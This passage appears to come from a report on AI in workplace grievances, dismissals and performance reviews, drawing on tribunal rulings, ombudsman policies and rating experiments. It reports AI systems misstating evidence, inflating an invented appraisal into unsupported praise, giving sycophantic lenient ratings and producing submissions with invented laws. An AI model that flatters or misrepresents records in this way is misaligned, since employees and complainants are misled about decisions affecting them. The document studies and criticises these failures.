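Green would keep human review but wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval. This process suits a government buying a risk-scoring system. It suits AI drafting less well, because the tool may arrive as a button in software the office already owns, and a manager can paste a file into a chatbot without asking anyone. The demand for evidence is easier to apply to drafting. None of the laws above sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, and an employer can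 comply with the ICO's draft criteria without measuring that share.

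## Grievances and complaints

A grievance is an employee's formal complaint to her employer. Members of the public can make similar complaints to a bank, a hospital or a government department. In either case, the organisation owes the complainant an accurate reply, and someone there must also hear her side and consider it before deciding. A letter can be entirely accurate even if nobody did this.

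British employers follow a code of practice from Acas, a public body that advises on workplace disputes and helps to settle them. Under the code, the employer investigates and meets the employee, who may bring a companion. The employer then decides, explains the decision in writing and offers an appeal. In a consultation on a new version of the code, Acas (2026) notes that employment tribunals must take the code into account and can adjust some awards by up to 25% when either side unreasonably fails to follow it.

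### From complaint to appeal

The table applies these steps to the employee whose manager refused her leave and, she says, called her unreliable. The handler is the person who runs the case for the employer.

| Step | AI could draft | Most damaging error | Would the handler notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | A summary of the complaint and file | Omits that she wanted the leave to care for her father | Yes, after reading the complaint itself |
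| Framing the issues | A list of questions to investigate | Leaves out whether the manager refused other people's requests | Probably not, but the employee would |
| Questioning witnesses | Interview questions | Has no follow-up to an ambiguous answer | Only during the interview |
| Weighing evidence | A table of evidence on each issue | Records an allegation as a fact | Yes, if familiar with the interview notes |
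| Deciding | A recommended outcome | Makes a plausible finding that the evidence does not justify | Often not, because no document settles it |
| Writing the outcome | The letter | Gives a reason that played no part in the decision | Yes, if the handler made the decision |
| Appeal | A reply to the grounds of appeal | Repeats the first decision's mistake | Not when working from the same summary |

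An error in framing the issues does the most lasting harm because it carries through to every later step. If the list covers only whether the leave policy allowed the refusal, nobody will ask witnesses how the manager treated other requests, and the letter may be accurate but fail to address the actual complaint. A tidy list looks complete to the handler, but the employee is much more likely to notice what is missing. The easiest safeguard is to send her the list before the interviews and ask what should be added.

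A model can write sensible questions for Ms Hall, who sits at the next desk. But if she says she never heard the remark, the interviewer has to think to ask whether she could have heard it, because she mentions her headphones only when asked. An interviewer working down a printed list may not ask that follow-up question, and no later check can recover the missing answer.

Mondaq's *AI Slop v Fair Work Commission* describes a case in which an AI confused evidence with findings. Emmanuel Tischler, an Australian employee, pasted the decision against him into Google AI and based nine grounds of appeal on the result. The Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal, noted that the grounds wrongly presented a commissioner's summary of the parties' evidence as the commissioner's own conclusions. A model that summarises an investigator's notes could make the same error by turning "the manager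 says the team was short of staff" into "the team was short of staff".

A neat table of evidence can also make an investigation look more thorough than it was, because it lists only the evidence that was collected. In *Clifton Diocese v Parker*, a British case that involved no AI, the investigator held the investigation interview without the accused employee, relied largely on one person's account and failed to look for evidence in the employee's favour, according to Mondaq's *Workplace Investigations*. A fluent outcome letter could have hidden all of these failings. The tribunal found the dismissal unfair, and the diocese did not appeal against that finding.

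An appeal adds little if the appeal manager gives the same summary to the same model, because the second answer will probably match the first and seem to confirm it.

### Why an accurate letter is not enough

Suppose two employees receive identical letters, both correct in every detail. An investigator wrote the first employee's letter after hearing her and reading her file. A model wrote the second employee's letter, and a head of department signed it without reading it. The second employee has still been wronged, though she could not tell by checking her letter for errors.

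Part of the reason is practical, since a hearing lets the employee name the second witness or explain why a damaging email looks worse than it is. This helps only if the person listening might change their mind. Because there was no hearing, the second letter was correct only by luck.

The rest of the reason applies whatever the result. The employer has power over the employee's job and asks her to accept that it has rejected her account of events. She can reasonably expect that a person weighed that account first and can answer her questions about it.

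For a complaint about a late refund, most people would probably prefer a correct decision in a week to a carefully considered one in three months, because the payment record settles the matter and a mistake is easy to reverse. The case for the faster decision is weaker when an employee's grievance depends on whom to believe. No record shows which answer is correct, so the employee's main assurance is that somebody weighed both accounts fairly.

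### The Burchell test and the prompt history

British law on dismissal for misconduct includes some of this in its main test, the Burchell test, named after a 1978 case. The test is whether the employer genuinely believed that the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief, and had investigated reasonably. It does not govern the rejection of a grievance, but it would apply if the employer in the example upheld the grievance and dismissed the manager over it.

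In *Generative AI and dismissal*, the employment lawyers Rhodes and Hornsey (2026) argue that using AI can undermine an employer's claim that it genuinely believed an employee was guilty and had reasonable grounds for that belief. A model cannot form a belief, so if the decision-maker appears to have relied on its conclusion, a tribunal may question whether anyone held one. If she relied on an AI summary that misstated the evidence, she may struggle to show that her grounds were reasonable. Rhodes and Hornsey compare this with cases in which human resources staff improperly influenced a disciplinary decision.

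Rhodes and Hornsey's point about grounds is the more convincing of the two. Managers often believe things because a colleague's report convinced them, and a head of department who is honestly convinced by an AI's analysis also holds a belief. But she may not have good grounds for it if she never opened the interview notes. Rhodes and Hornsey cite no ruling on an employer that used AI in this way, so their argument is a prediction about how tribunals will apply an old test.

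Tribunals may be able to see what a decision-maker relied on. They treat almost any recorded information as a document, so Rhodes and Hornsey think an employer will probably have to disclose relevant prompts, uploaded files and outputs. Suppose a log shows that someone asked an AI tool for "a letter dismissing him for misconduct" on 2 April, a week before the disciplinary hearing. Even if the letter describes the hearing at length, a tribunal could infer from the log that the employer had already decided to dismiss the employee.

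The chatbot log can also protect a careful employer. If the prompt came after the hearing and set out the decision-maker's findings with a page reference for each, it is good evidence that she reached them herself. But disclosure is a weak safeguard overall, because most complaints never reach a tribunal, and a manager who uses a chatbot on her own phone may leave no record for her employer to find.

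Employees who use AI also leave records. IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* reports that a Dutch recruitment firm dismissed a consultant partly over questions he had asked ChatGPT about an exit payment. Colleagues had found the questions on his work laptop. In May 2026 a court called his conduct partly blameworthy but not serious enough for immediate dismissal.

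### Two employers who used ChatGPT

Two Australian rulings concern employers who wrote to staff with ChatGPT, though in neither case did the employer ask it to decide anything.

In *Lord v Millet Hospitality Geelong* (2025), the owner of a serviced apartment business emailed his housekeeping supervisor, Hayley Lord, that the business had "made the difficult decision" to remove her position. The same email offered to discuss other roles "before any final steps are taken". The industry's legally binding employment conditions required him to consult her before making a final decision. He argued that he had not yet made one. He said that he was not a native English speaker and that the email, which he had written with ChatGPT's help, might not have captured his meaning.

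HRD's *Owner used ChatGPT to draft redundancy notice* reports that the commissioner rejected this because the owner had repeated the decision in later messages and in his evidence. The owner had also conceded that consultation could only have given Lord more time before she left. The commissioner accepted that the business no longer needed the role but ruled the dismissal unfair. Lord received one week's pay, A$1,162 before tax, plus pension contributions, because a proper consultation would have taken about a week.

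CGLaw's *Dismissed by ChatGPT*, a law firm's commentary, concludes that employers must check AI-drafted letters for unintended meanings. The advice is sensible, but this case does little to support it. The email accurately conveyed the owner's decision, and proofreading would not have fixed his fault, which was deciding before he consulted Lord. The commissioner's criticism about basic decency also seems to concern the owner's failure to speak to her in person, although they had been at work together that day, rather than his use of ChatGPT. The small award shows that skipping a consultation can cost an employer little when it would not have changed the result.

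In the other case, Tim Houweling, a director of a Perth law firm, lost patience with a legal assistant's absences and used ChatGPT to write a text message ending the man's employment for "abandonment". According to CCIWA's *ChatGPT at centre of unfair dismissal case*, the assistant had a migraine, had told another director on both mornings and had supplied medical certificates. HR Leader's *Legal assistant fired in ChatGPT text message* reports that the two men met the next day and the firm offered the assistant a promotion.

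The firm later argued that the message had not ended his employment. In July 2024 the Fair Work Commission held that it clearly had, and that the firm could not withdraw it without his consent. The ruling let his claim go ahead but did not decide whether the dismissal was unlawful. Better wording would not have helped here either, since the mistake was about why he was absent, which Houweling needed to ask his fellow director about rather than a chatbot.

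### Complaints written with AI

Complainants also use AI to draft their submissions, often with good reason. Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, says that AI can help people who struggle with English or have neurodevelopmental conditions to explain what happened to them. Harris is chief operating officer of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms. The service also receives AI-written submissions that cite invented laws, misquoted regulations and past decisions it never made.

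In a small sample of cases, up to a third of replies to the service's initial assessments appeared to be AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted. Harris does not give the sample size, and staff can only guess which texts an AI wrote. The figure covers only people who replied to an assessment, who may use AI more than other complainants. The most extreme submissions came from paid representatives, some of whom sent more than 200 pages in reply to a six-page provisional decision. Such a reply takes over six and a half hours to read at the two minutes a page assumed earlier.

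Law firms describe a similar pattern in workplace grievances. Mondaq's *The Rise Of AI-generated Workplace Disputes* says that some employers receive grievances of hundreds of pages. Mondaq's *How AI Is Changing Employment Disputes In England And Wales* says that AI can turn ten overlapping concerns into ten apparently separate allegations, which an employer may investigate one by one. These firms sell advice on the problem and offer no counts, so its extent is unclear. Acas, which has less to gain, says that both employers' and workers' representatives have complained of unnecessarily long and complex written grievances, but it doesn't attribute the length or complexity to AI.

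Other submissions misdescribe real cases. Mondaq's article on Tischler also covers Sarah Byrne, who argued that an industry's employment conditions applied to her as a workplace safety adviser. She cited a case that she said was about a safety adviser, but it was about a traffic controller.

An unreliable AI-drafted document can still contain a point worth hearing. A Mr Hancox used ChatGPT to generate a written argument of about 300 pages and almost 132,000 words, which he submitted to Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal, where the limit is normally 20 pages. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take almost nine hours. He admitted that much of it lacked credibility. The tribunal still allowed one ground of appeal to go to a full hearing, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *AI-Generated Pleadings And Submissions* (2026). That ground was whether he had received fair notice, and a fair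 chance to respond, before an earlier tribunal considered striking out his case.

The tribunal also set minimum standards for AI-assisted documents. They must follow the procedural rules, contain only relevant material, and be checked for accuracy as thoroughly as is reasonably possible. It added that nobody may leave the checking to the other side. That principle would be equally fair in a workplace, where an employer should not send an unchecked outcome letter and leave the employee to find the mistakes on appeal.

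Most of the advice to employers is to talk to the person who complained. Mondaq's *AI-assisted Grievances* suggests inviting the employee to explain in her own words what happened and what she wants. It warns against dismissing a grievance because it uses American spelling or sounds legalistic. Some employers are introducing page limits, and Acas's draft code encourages workers to begin with a short, clear explanation. Short complaints would help, provided that the employer lets people add detail later, as the draft also says. Taylor, in *Consulting on updates to the Acas disciplinary and grievance Code*, expects the new code to take effect in 2027. Acas has asked whether the code or the accompanying guidance should deal with AI.

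### When both sides use AI

An employer that receives 40 pages of AI-written allegations has a strong incentive to have an AI summarise them. One model has then turned the employee's concerns into a complaint, another summarises it, and perhaps a third drafts the outcome letter. If each of all three steps preserves a given concern 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, only about 73% of her concerns reach the letter. The process can also introduce claims she never meant to make. A model might add "victimisation" to her complaint, and the employer's model might then draft a detailed rejection of that claim.

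Someone who receives a letter about a grievance can paste it into a chatbot and get a new list of objections within a minute. Each side can answer the other with little effort, but finding out what happened takes as long as ever, so the exchange may grow for weeks without either side learning anything.

In the Irish case *Oliveira v Ryanair*, a former employee claimed about €2,300 in pay. The airline sent him payslips and three explanations over seven months. Mondaq's *Cleared For Take-off* reports that he never engaged with them. When he could not explain his own argument at the hearing, the adjudication officer concluded that an AI had prepared it. The officer dismissed the claim and found that the man owed Ryanair €700.

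An Australian childcare worker, Ms Yang, may have similarly lost her chance to be heard. Her employer asked why it should not dismiss her, given that she was medically unfit to return. In her reply, she argued about workplace adjustments instead. Mondaq's *Self-represented individuals beware* quotes the commissioner's view that ChatGPT may have helped write the reply, which would explain why it did not answer the question. A meeting could have revealed the misunderstanding before the employer dismissed her.

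Asking people to explain a document in their own words is therefore a useful test, and employers should face it too. An appeal manager could ask whoever signed the outcome letter why she preferred the manager's account. If she has to check the letter for the answer, she probably did not reach that finding herself.

In reported rulings, most of the criticism is of employees. In the Fair Work Commission's *Reece Hoverd v M & J D Pty. Ltd* (2026), the deputy president recorded the applicant's use of AI and misrepresentations, and recommended an application for costs. This pattern is weak evidence that employers use AI more carefully, because an unrepresented employee submits AI-written text directly to the tribunal, while an employer's prompts and drafts stay in its own files unless someone obtains disclosure.

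### Decide first, then let AI draft

Rhodes and Hornsey propose that the decision-maker personally review the evidence and decide which allegations to uphold, and why, before using AI. She may then use it only to help draft the outcome letter.

1. The employer owes the employee a decision by a person who has considered the evidence and her account of it.
2. Someone who sees a proposed decision first tends to adopt it, or to read the evidence in its favour.
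3. Afterwards, neither she nor anyone else can reliably tell whether she would have reached that decision alone.
4. Once she has decided and recorded her reasons, a model that words them cannot change the outcome, provided that she checks the letter against her record.

How widely the first premise applies depends on what is at stake, as the late refund shows. Research on anchoring and confirmation bias supports the second, although nobody has measured the effect on grievance decisions. The second premise applies just as much to a recommendation from a human resources officer, so an employer that adopts the rule for AI should arguably make its human advisers wait too.

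The third premise explains why the order matters more than a promise to keep an open mind. An appeal manager can check whether a dated note of the decision-maker's findings came before the draft, but cannot check what she was thinking. The decision-maker could have a chatbot write the note too, so the date is useful evidence but not proof.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because writing reasons is often part of deciding. American judges say an opinion "won't write" when the result seemed right until they tried to justify it. Suppose the investigator believes the manager because she thinks his story never changed. When she writes that down, she checks the two interviews and finds that it did change. If she instead tells a model only that she found him credible, it may write "his account was consistent throughout", and she may accept the sentence because it sounds like what she was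 thinking.

The investigator can answer most of this objection by writing the reasons herself, in a rough note that states each finding, the evidence for and against it, and what decided it. In the earlier example, she needed 90 minutes to write a letter and 30 to check a draft. If the note takes another 30, AI saves her half an hour per letter instead of an hour. The model still supplies the case history, the policy wording, the layout and the tone.

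A decision can also take shape long before anyone drafts the letter. If an AI summary describes a dispute as one about staffing levels, the investigator may never think of it as one about carer's leave. Rhodes and Hornsey avoid this by requiring her to review the evidence personally, but reviewing 200 pages takes almost seven hours.

A reasonable compromise is for the person handling the complaint to divide the file. She reads the complaint, the interview notes and the disputed emails herself, perhaps 40 pages in 80 minutes, and uses AI to search the other 160 pages of rotas and routine messages. If she asks for every day when the team was fully staffed, with page numbers, she can check the results more easily than a summary saying that the team was short of staff. This saves time, but the search may still miss a page, so she should read the whole file when someone's job depends on it.

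The Australian cases show a larger gap in the rule. Both employers followed it by deciding before they used ChatGPT, but one decided before consulting his employee and the other before asking why his employee was absent. A better rule would be to hear the person first, then decide, then draft. This cannot guarantee fairness, since a biased manager may make up her mind before the meeting, but it ensures that the letter is not drafted before the employee has been heard.

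### What two ombudsmen allow

Ombudsmen promise that people will decide complaints, but this is a weaker promise than requiring caseworkers to reach their own view before seeing an AI recommendation. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman investigates complaints about the National Health Service in England and UK government departments. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026) bars AI from deciding any complaint that has passed the triage stage. The policy allows AI to give caseworkers summaries, evidence and recommendations, and does not require them to reach their own view first.

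The policy includes safeguards that many employers lack. Trained staff must validate AI outputs before they enter formal casework, and the organisation must log all prompts and outputs. New caseworkers must still learn to do the job without AI, which should slow the loss of skill that comes from only approving drafts. The policy gives an example of an AI-related incident in which a caseworker relies on an inaccurate summary without checking it. The concern is justified, but validation will catch such an error only if the caseworker compares the summary with the file.

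The obvious gap in the policy is triage, because it leaves room for AI alone to reject a complaint at this stage. Complainants then have a right to ask for a human review. This may be adequate when the complaint is plainly about a body that the ombudsman cannot investigate. It is less reassuring when the system has misunderstood a badly written complaint, because a person who struggled to explain the problem once may not manage to challenge the refusal.

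Harris says that decisions at the Financial Ombudsman Service "will remain human" and that AI will support investigators without replacing their judgement. He does not say whether investigators may see a proposed outcome before forming a view. That detail matters more than the promise, because an investigator could accept every recommendation and the decisions would still nominally be human.

The two ombudsmen also have to tell people how they use AI. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman gives complainants the right to know when it used AI, what role the AI played and how much human oversight there was. It requires visible marking only for content generated entirely by AI, and it exempts tools that help staff draft documents. It promises an explanation to anyone who requests one, so a complainant may have to ask to find out that her decision letter began as an AI draft.

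## Performance evaluation

A manager who checks a draft appraisal often has only a few notes of his own and his memory of the year to compare it with, whereas an investigator who checks a grievance letter can use emails and interview notes that other people wrote. The manager knows the employee well, so he should notice mistakes that a distant head of department would miss. But the draft is based on what he told the model, and if he forgot something or got it wrong then, he will probably do so again when he checks.

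### Why there is no true rating

An appraisal describes how well someone did their job, usually over a year, and often includes a rating on a five-point scale. There is seldom a correct rating to check it against. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, give the example of chief executives, for whom no objective standard settles how much this year's profit should count relative to the company's future value. Ordinary jobs have the same problem. One payroll officer may be slow and never make a mistake, while another is quick and makes a few. Two managers could agree on these facts and still disagree about who deserves the higher rating.

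An evaluation also includes only some of the evidence. Suppose an analyst called Priya wrote 24 reports last year and delivered two late. A manager who mentions only the late ones has written nothing false, but a reader will get the wrong idea of her performance.

The parts of an appraisal differ in how far anyone can check them.

| Part | Example | Who can check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
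| Recorded facts | "Two of her reports were late" | Anyone with the delivery dates, and Priya from memory | Little, if the records are complete |
| Selection of episodes | Mentions the late reports but not the other 22 | Priya, and colleagues for the work they saw | Which episodes deserve the space |
| Interpretation | "She struggles with deadlines" | Priya and colleagues, who may know another explanation | Which explanation is right, if no record shows the cause |
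| Rating | "3, meets expectations" | Another manager, by comparing similar staff | Whether the whole group's ratings are too high |
| Advice | "Take a course in planning" | Nobody until she has tried it | Whether she would have improved anyway |

The manager can check the facts in the draft as well as anyone, but he will have trouble judging whether it covers the right episodes, because the missing ones are those he has forgotten. His own boss, who may have to approve the appraisal, has usually seen even less of Priya's work.

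### Five notes become a review

Suppose Priya's manager made five notes during the year.

1. "Feb: rebuilt budget spreadsheet, saves us some time"
2. "June + Sept reports late. June was the server outage"
3. "Helped Sam with new system"
4. "Quiet in meetings, good when asked"
5. "Wants to lead a project. Not sure yet"

In December he pastes them into a chatbot and asks for a professional annual review. The model returns this (both texts are invented):

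"Priya had a strong year. She led a redesign of the team's budgeting process that made it significantly more efficient. She is a generous mentor who supports colleagues through change. She should manage deadlines better and contribute more proactively in meetings. She is ready to lead a project."

| Notes | Draft | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No overall verdict | "had a strong year" | Added a verdict |
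| Rebuilt a spreadsheet, which saves some time | "led a redesign" with "significant efficiencies" | Strengthened both the task and the result |
| Two late reports, one because of an outage | "should strengthen her management of deadlines" | Dropped the number and the outage, and added a cause |
| Helped Sam | "a generous mentor" to "colleagues" | Strengthened one occasion into a habit |
| Quiet, but good when asked | "contribute more proactively" | Dropped the praise and kept the criticism |
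| Wants to lead a project, manager unsure | "ready to lead a project" | Turned a doubt into an endorsement |

The draft omits the outage, misstates the manager's note by claiming that the employee is ready to lead, and opens with an unsupported judgement. It contains no invented events.

The manager could easily read all this as his own view, because he recognises the subject of nearly every sentence from his notes. He did think well of Priya for helping Sam, and "generous mentor" is a nicer phrase than he would have come up with. By December he may not remember how doubtful he was about the project. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, freelancers became more confident in a whole answer after finding support for part of it. The manager could do the same, although nobody seems to have tested this on appraisals.

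Comparing the draft with the notes would take him a few minutes and would reveal every change in the table. It would not remind him of the 22 punctual reports, because he never wrote them down. Korn Ferry's *Is AI Mucking Up Performance Reviews?* (2025) gives similar examples of missing context. A tool may report that someone missed her sales target but omit the three months she spent on a special assignment, or report that she missed meetings but omit that she was on maternity leave. A manager would normally remember a maternity leave, but he is more likely to forget a server outage in June.

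### What companies allow

JPMorgan Chase, a bank with more than 300,000 employees, lets managers use its internal chatbot to help write reviews but forbids them to use AI to assign performance scores or decide pay or promotion, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Carrier Management (2025). Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews* adds that the guidance describes AI as a "starting point" and makes staff responsible for what they submit.

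The ban on scoring is sensible, but it is hard to keep wording and scoring apart. If Priya's manager opens a draft that begins "Priya had a strong year", he still picks the score himself, but after reading a verdict. Using AI as a "starting point" also reverses the order Rhodes and Hornsey propose for dismissals, where the decision-maker settles her findings before a model words them. In Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025), the employment lawyer David Walton advises companies to start from human-written content and warns against having a model build a whole review from unorganised notes, which is roughly what Priya's manager did.

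Dellarocas (2026) writes in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse* that Citi's Performance Assist drafts evaluations from data across the bank, and that Boston Consulting Group's assistant reportedly cuts the time spent writing reviews by 40%. We cannot tell whether that saving is a good thing without knowing how much of the remaining time goes on checking. According to The Business Times' *Go ahead, let AI write your performance review*, Disney encourages employees to prepare their own reviews with AI and gives them sample prompts. A manager may then use a chatbot to write an appraisal based on an AI-written self-assessment.

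Some tools produce the judgement itself. Rippling, a payroll company, sells Talent Signal, which analyses new employees' first 90 days of work, such as the code they wrote or the customer queries they handled. It labels each person "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention", and the manager can respond with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A thumbs up takes a second and doesn't show whether the manager looked at the work.

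Surveys suggest that many managers use AI for performance reviews, but they come from companies with products to sell. TechRadar's *Huge numbers of managers admit to using AI* reported in 2025 that 41% of managers surveyed by ZeroBounce had used AI to draft or revise a review. A year later, Headway found that 33% had used it to write feedback or prepare a review. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* presents this as a fall, but the two companies asked different questions of different people, so their figures do not show that use declined.

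### Lenient models

Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of S&P 500 companies, giving it only each person's name and company. On an ordinary five-point scale, about 60% received the middle rating. The researchers then told the model to give a 1 only to the worst fifth, a 2 to the next fifth and so on. It gave a 1 to one chief executive (0.2%) and a 2 to 3.4%. When it rated them in groups of five, the share given a 1 rose to 0.8%.

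Human managers also avoid low ratings and give most people middling ones. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learned this pattern from human writing about leaders, which tends to be favorable. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it.

In a second study, the model wrote applications for junior jobs at five set levels of quality, and a separate session of the same model rated them. When it rated them one at a time on the ordinary scale, most of the worst applications received a 2 or a 3. When it rated five together and had to sort them into fifths, the ratings were spread almost evenly, as they should have been. Comparing people side by side seems to help when the differences are clear. They were unusually clear here because the same model wrote and rated the applications, presumably with the same idea of what makes one bad.

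For written reviews, the closest evidence comes from experiments in which models review scientific papers. *Gen-Review* (2025), a large collection of such reviews, found that models asked for a neutral review leaned strongly towards accepting the paper. Those asked for a positive review almost always gave it 8 or 9, and those asked for a negative one always recommended rejection. This looks like the sycophancy described earlier, and a request for an encouraging review of Priya would probably have the same effect. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models gave papers higher scores than human reviewers did and missed most of the 145 planted errors. Adding one sentence telling the models to verify the content roughly doubled the number of errors they caught.

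A model's scores may also depend on how confident the writing sounds. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested six models on papers rewritten to sound more or less confident. All six scored the less confident versions below the originals, and two, including GPT-5.5, scored the more confident versions above them. If a model scores self-assessments in the same way, someone who writes "I helped to improve the spreadsheet" will score lower than someone who writes "I transformed our budgeting" about the same work. Disney's prompts might reduce that gap by making everyone sound confident, but then a manager would learn nothing from how confident an employee sounds.

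Removing names may not be enough to prevent gender bias. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found that AI feedback on student essays varied more with implicit gender cues in the text than with an explicit statement of gender. But in another study, the two models that missed the planted errors barely changed their scores when the researchers changed the author's identity. Neither study involved performance appraisals.

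Dellarocas argues that AI also makes reviews sound alike, because careful and careless managers' reviews come out in the same fluent, confident tone. A promotion committee could once take a vague, hurried review as a sign that the manager had put little thought into it. Researchers have measured the bunching of ratings, but his claim about the prose is still mostly an observation. It fits the earlier finding that cancer specialists wrote more similar replies when they worked from AI drafts.

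### Lenient managers

Managers sometimes disagree with an algorithm without good reason. In an experiment published in *The Accounting Review* as "Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell", Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a fictional employee. The managers saw an algorithm's score for how well the employee dealt with customers. The researchers randomly varied whether the score was high or low and how much control the managers had over it. Some could change nothing, some could adjust the final score, and others could change the weight the algorithm gave each part of the customer feedback.

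UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* reports that about 60% of managers used an algorithm's performance score when it was high, compared with 42% when it was low. Reluctance to use a low score was associated with worry about damaging the relationship with the employee, not with doubts about the algorithm's quality. Letting managers adjust the final score made no difference, but letting them change the algorithm's weights raised the use of low scores to 63%, which closed the gap.

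The researchers attribute this to managers feeling that they understood the calculation when they could change the weights. *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, which appears to be an earlier version of the work, gives the same explanation. However, the 63% figure measures willingness to use the algorithm, not the accuracy of the result. The employee was invented, so there was no true rating to compare with the score, and a manager who can change the weights can also use them to raise a low score.

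The total override rate would not show how selective these managers were. If a tool gave 50 employees high scores and 50 low ones, managers who behaved like those in the experiment would ignore about 20 of the high scores and 29 of the low ones, so poor performers would get most of the benefit. Humphreys recommends that organisations look for this pattern.

The experiment used a calculated score, so its results apply only indirectly to a chatbot's draft. Still, if models produce favourable reviews and managers object mainly to harsh judgements, flattering errors are the most likely to go uncorrected. Priya's manager might well soften the sentence about deadlines, but he has much less reason to object to "ready to lead a project".

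### Where a model rates better than people

Rilke and Sliwka's third study is the best evidence for AI ratings. It reused an experiment in which workers typed out text from blurry images, ten on each of ten pages. Human raters saw how many images a worker got right on one random page and the average for all workers, 42.5%. They then estimated the worker's percentage over all ten pages.

One page is weak evidence, since a worker may have been lucky or had an easy page. The best estimate therefore lies between that page and the average. The model's ratings almost exactly followed

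rating = 42.5 + 0.525 × (page result − 42.5)

which is close to the best anyone could do with this information. For a worker who got three out of ten right, it gives 36. Human raters gave such a worker about 35 on average, but about 45 when they knew that the rating would decide the worker's bonus. The bonus made no difference to the model.

Human raters who saw the same result also gave widely different ratings. The page result and the bonus together explained 27% of the variation in human ratings, and most of the rest came from differences between the raters. The same two factors explained 99% of the variation in the model's ratings. On average, the model's ratings were about nine points closer to the truth than the humans' without a bonus, and almost 13 points closer with one.

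Relationships influence ratings in real companies too. Artz, Deller and Leonelli (2025) found that employees of an online retailer gave higher ratings when the colleague they rated was also rating them. Some of these pairs may have worked together unusually well, but an employer would be unwise to rely on that explanation.

The model did well because the job had a countable result and the researchers supplied the average. When both are available, a spreadsheet can apply the formula above just as well. Most office work is more like a chief executive's year than a page of blurry images, and the same model judged that kind of work as leniently as people do.

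A better argument for using AI in reviews of ordinary jobs is that managers remember and read little of their employees' work. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, points out in the Carrier Management article that bosses give too much weight to recent months, and he thinks AI can often be more objective. Benjamin Levick, who leads AI at the corporate card company Ramp, imagines a manager with a few hours to spare who reads 2% of someone's work and bases the whole review on it. He would rather the manager did as he does, using AI to summarise the rest but forming his own opinions. This is reasonable, although the summary may omit things and the manager will not have time to find out what.

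Korn Ferry reports that employees complain of arbitrary and unclear feedback. AI can make feedback clearer by turning a manager's note that Priya is "good when asked" into a polished sentence, but it has no record of the meeting in May when her answer to a question saved the team a week. If the manager tells it to be more specific, it may invent an example.

### How employees see it

Employees who expect unfair treatment may prefer to have an AI evaluate them. Yunshil Cha, an accounting professor, asked 120 people to imagine that either an AI or a human supervisor would evaluate them. Some learned that the human supervisor had recommended their teammates for promotion instead of them. On a seven-point scale, these participants rated the AI 4.66 for trustworthiness and the human supervisor 2.71, according to the University of New Hampshire's *UNH research finds employees perceive computers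 as more trustworthy* (2025). When the human supervisor had recommended them, the scores were 4.43 for the AI and 5.08 for the supervisor.

Trust in the AI hardly changed, while trust in the supervisor differed by more than two points. The result therefore reflects distrust of a hostile boss more than enthusiasm for AI. The imagined AI also worked without human involvement. When a manager uses a chatbot to write up his own notes, the evaluation will be better written but will still contain the bias the employee fears.

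Cappelli expects people to take a review less seriously once they know that AI helped to write it, because they will wonder whether the boss believes what it says. In ZeroBounce's survey, 26% of employees already suspected that AI had generated theirs. *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback*, a field experiment published in 2021 by Siliang Tong and colleagues, supports this concern. Feedback from an AI improved employees' performance, but telling them that it came from an AI reduced the benefit. The reduction was smaller for people who had been at the company longer. The AI in that experiment assessed the work itself, so the result may not apply to a review that AI drafts from a manager's notes.

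As with grievance letters, an employer has a reason not to disclose that it used AI, because people may trust it less if they know. But that loss of trust is partly deserved if Priya's manager cannot explain what he meant by "generous mentor".

### Using AI to look for evidence

Dellarocas thinks companies should use AI to find evidence for performance reviews instead of drafting them. Reviews are unreliable because managers judge inconsistently and remember only part of the year. A drafting tool fixes neither problem and makes both harder to see. The same technology could easily search a year's documents for what an employee did. For example, a manager could ask when she changed the direction of a project and read the memo that the search finds, instead of asking for a paragraph about her strategic thinking. Every result should link to its source, people should do all the interpreting, and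 AI should never produce a rating.

This fits the earlier evidence that a page from the file helps a reviewer more than a model's explanation does. In Priya's case, a search for the June report might find the message about the server outage, which would correct the most damaging sentence in the review.

Dellarocas reports no trial of the idea, and it has several weaknesses. The search finds only what people wrote down. If Priya spent an afternoon at Sam's desk explaining the new system, she may have left no record of it, while a colleague who wrote a long email about helping someone will look like the better mentor. The manager can check each episode the search finds but not whether it missed a more important one, so the selection remains almost as hard to verify as before.

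Protecting employees' privacy makes this problem worse. Dellarocas suggests mapping influence through email threads and meeting transcripts, but he also wants reviews to rely on formal documents and exclude private messages and casual conversations. He is right to exclude these, because people would otherwise write every message with their appraisal in mind. But much of the mentoring and conflict resolution he hopes to reveal happens in casual conversation. He would also let employees choose which episodes to include, which would protect them from surveillance, but few would choose the September report.

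The documents may not show whose thinking they contain. The Business Times' *Performance appraisals* reports that in a survey for the software company monday.com, 63% of business leaders in Singapore said it had become harder to judge an employee's original contribution. The figure may overstate the problem elsewhere, because it was the highest among the seven countries surveyed and monday.com sells tools for managing work. But if a model drafted the memo that impressed Priya's manager, a link to it proves only that she sent it.

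On balance, using AI to search for evidence is better than using it to polish a review, because it gives the manager something to check. It also takes longer than generating a finished review, which may be why companies have been slower to adopt it.

### When a sentence becomes evidence

Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers, told Bloomberg Government that appraisals feed into decisions about promotions, pay, bonuses and redundancies, and that a flaw in an appraisal carries over into every later decision based on it. If a company's old reviews were harsher on one group of employees, she added, an AI tool may repeat the pattern more consistently than people would.

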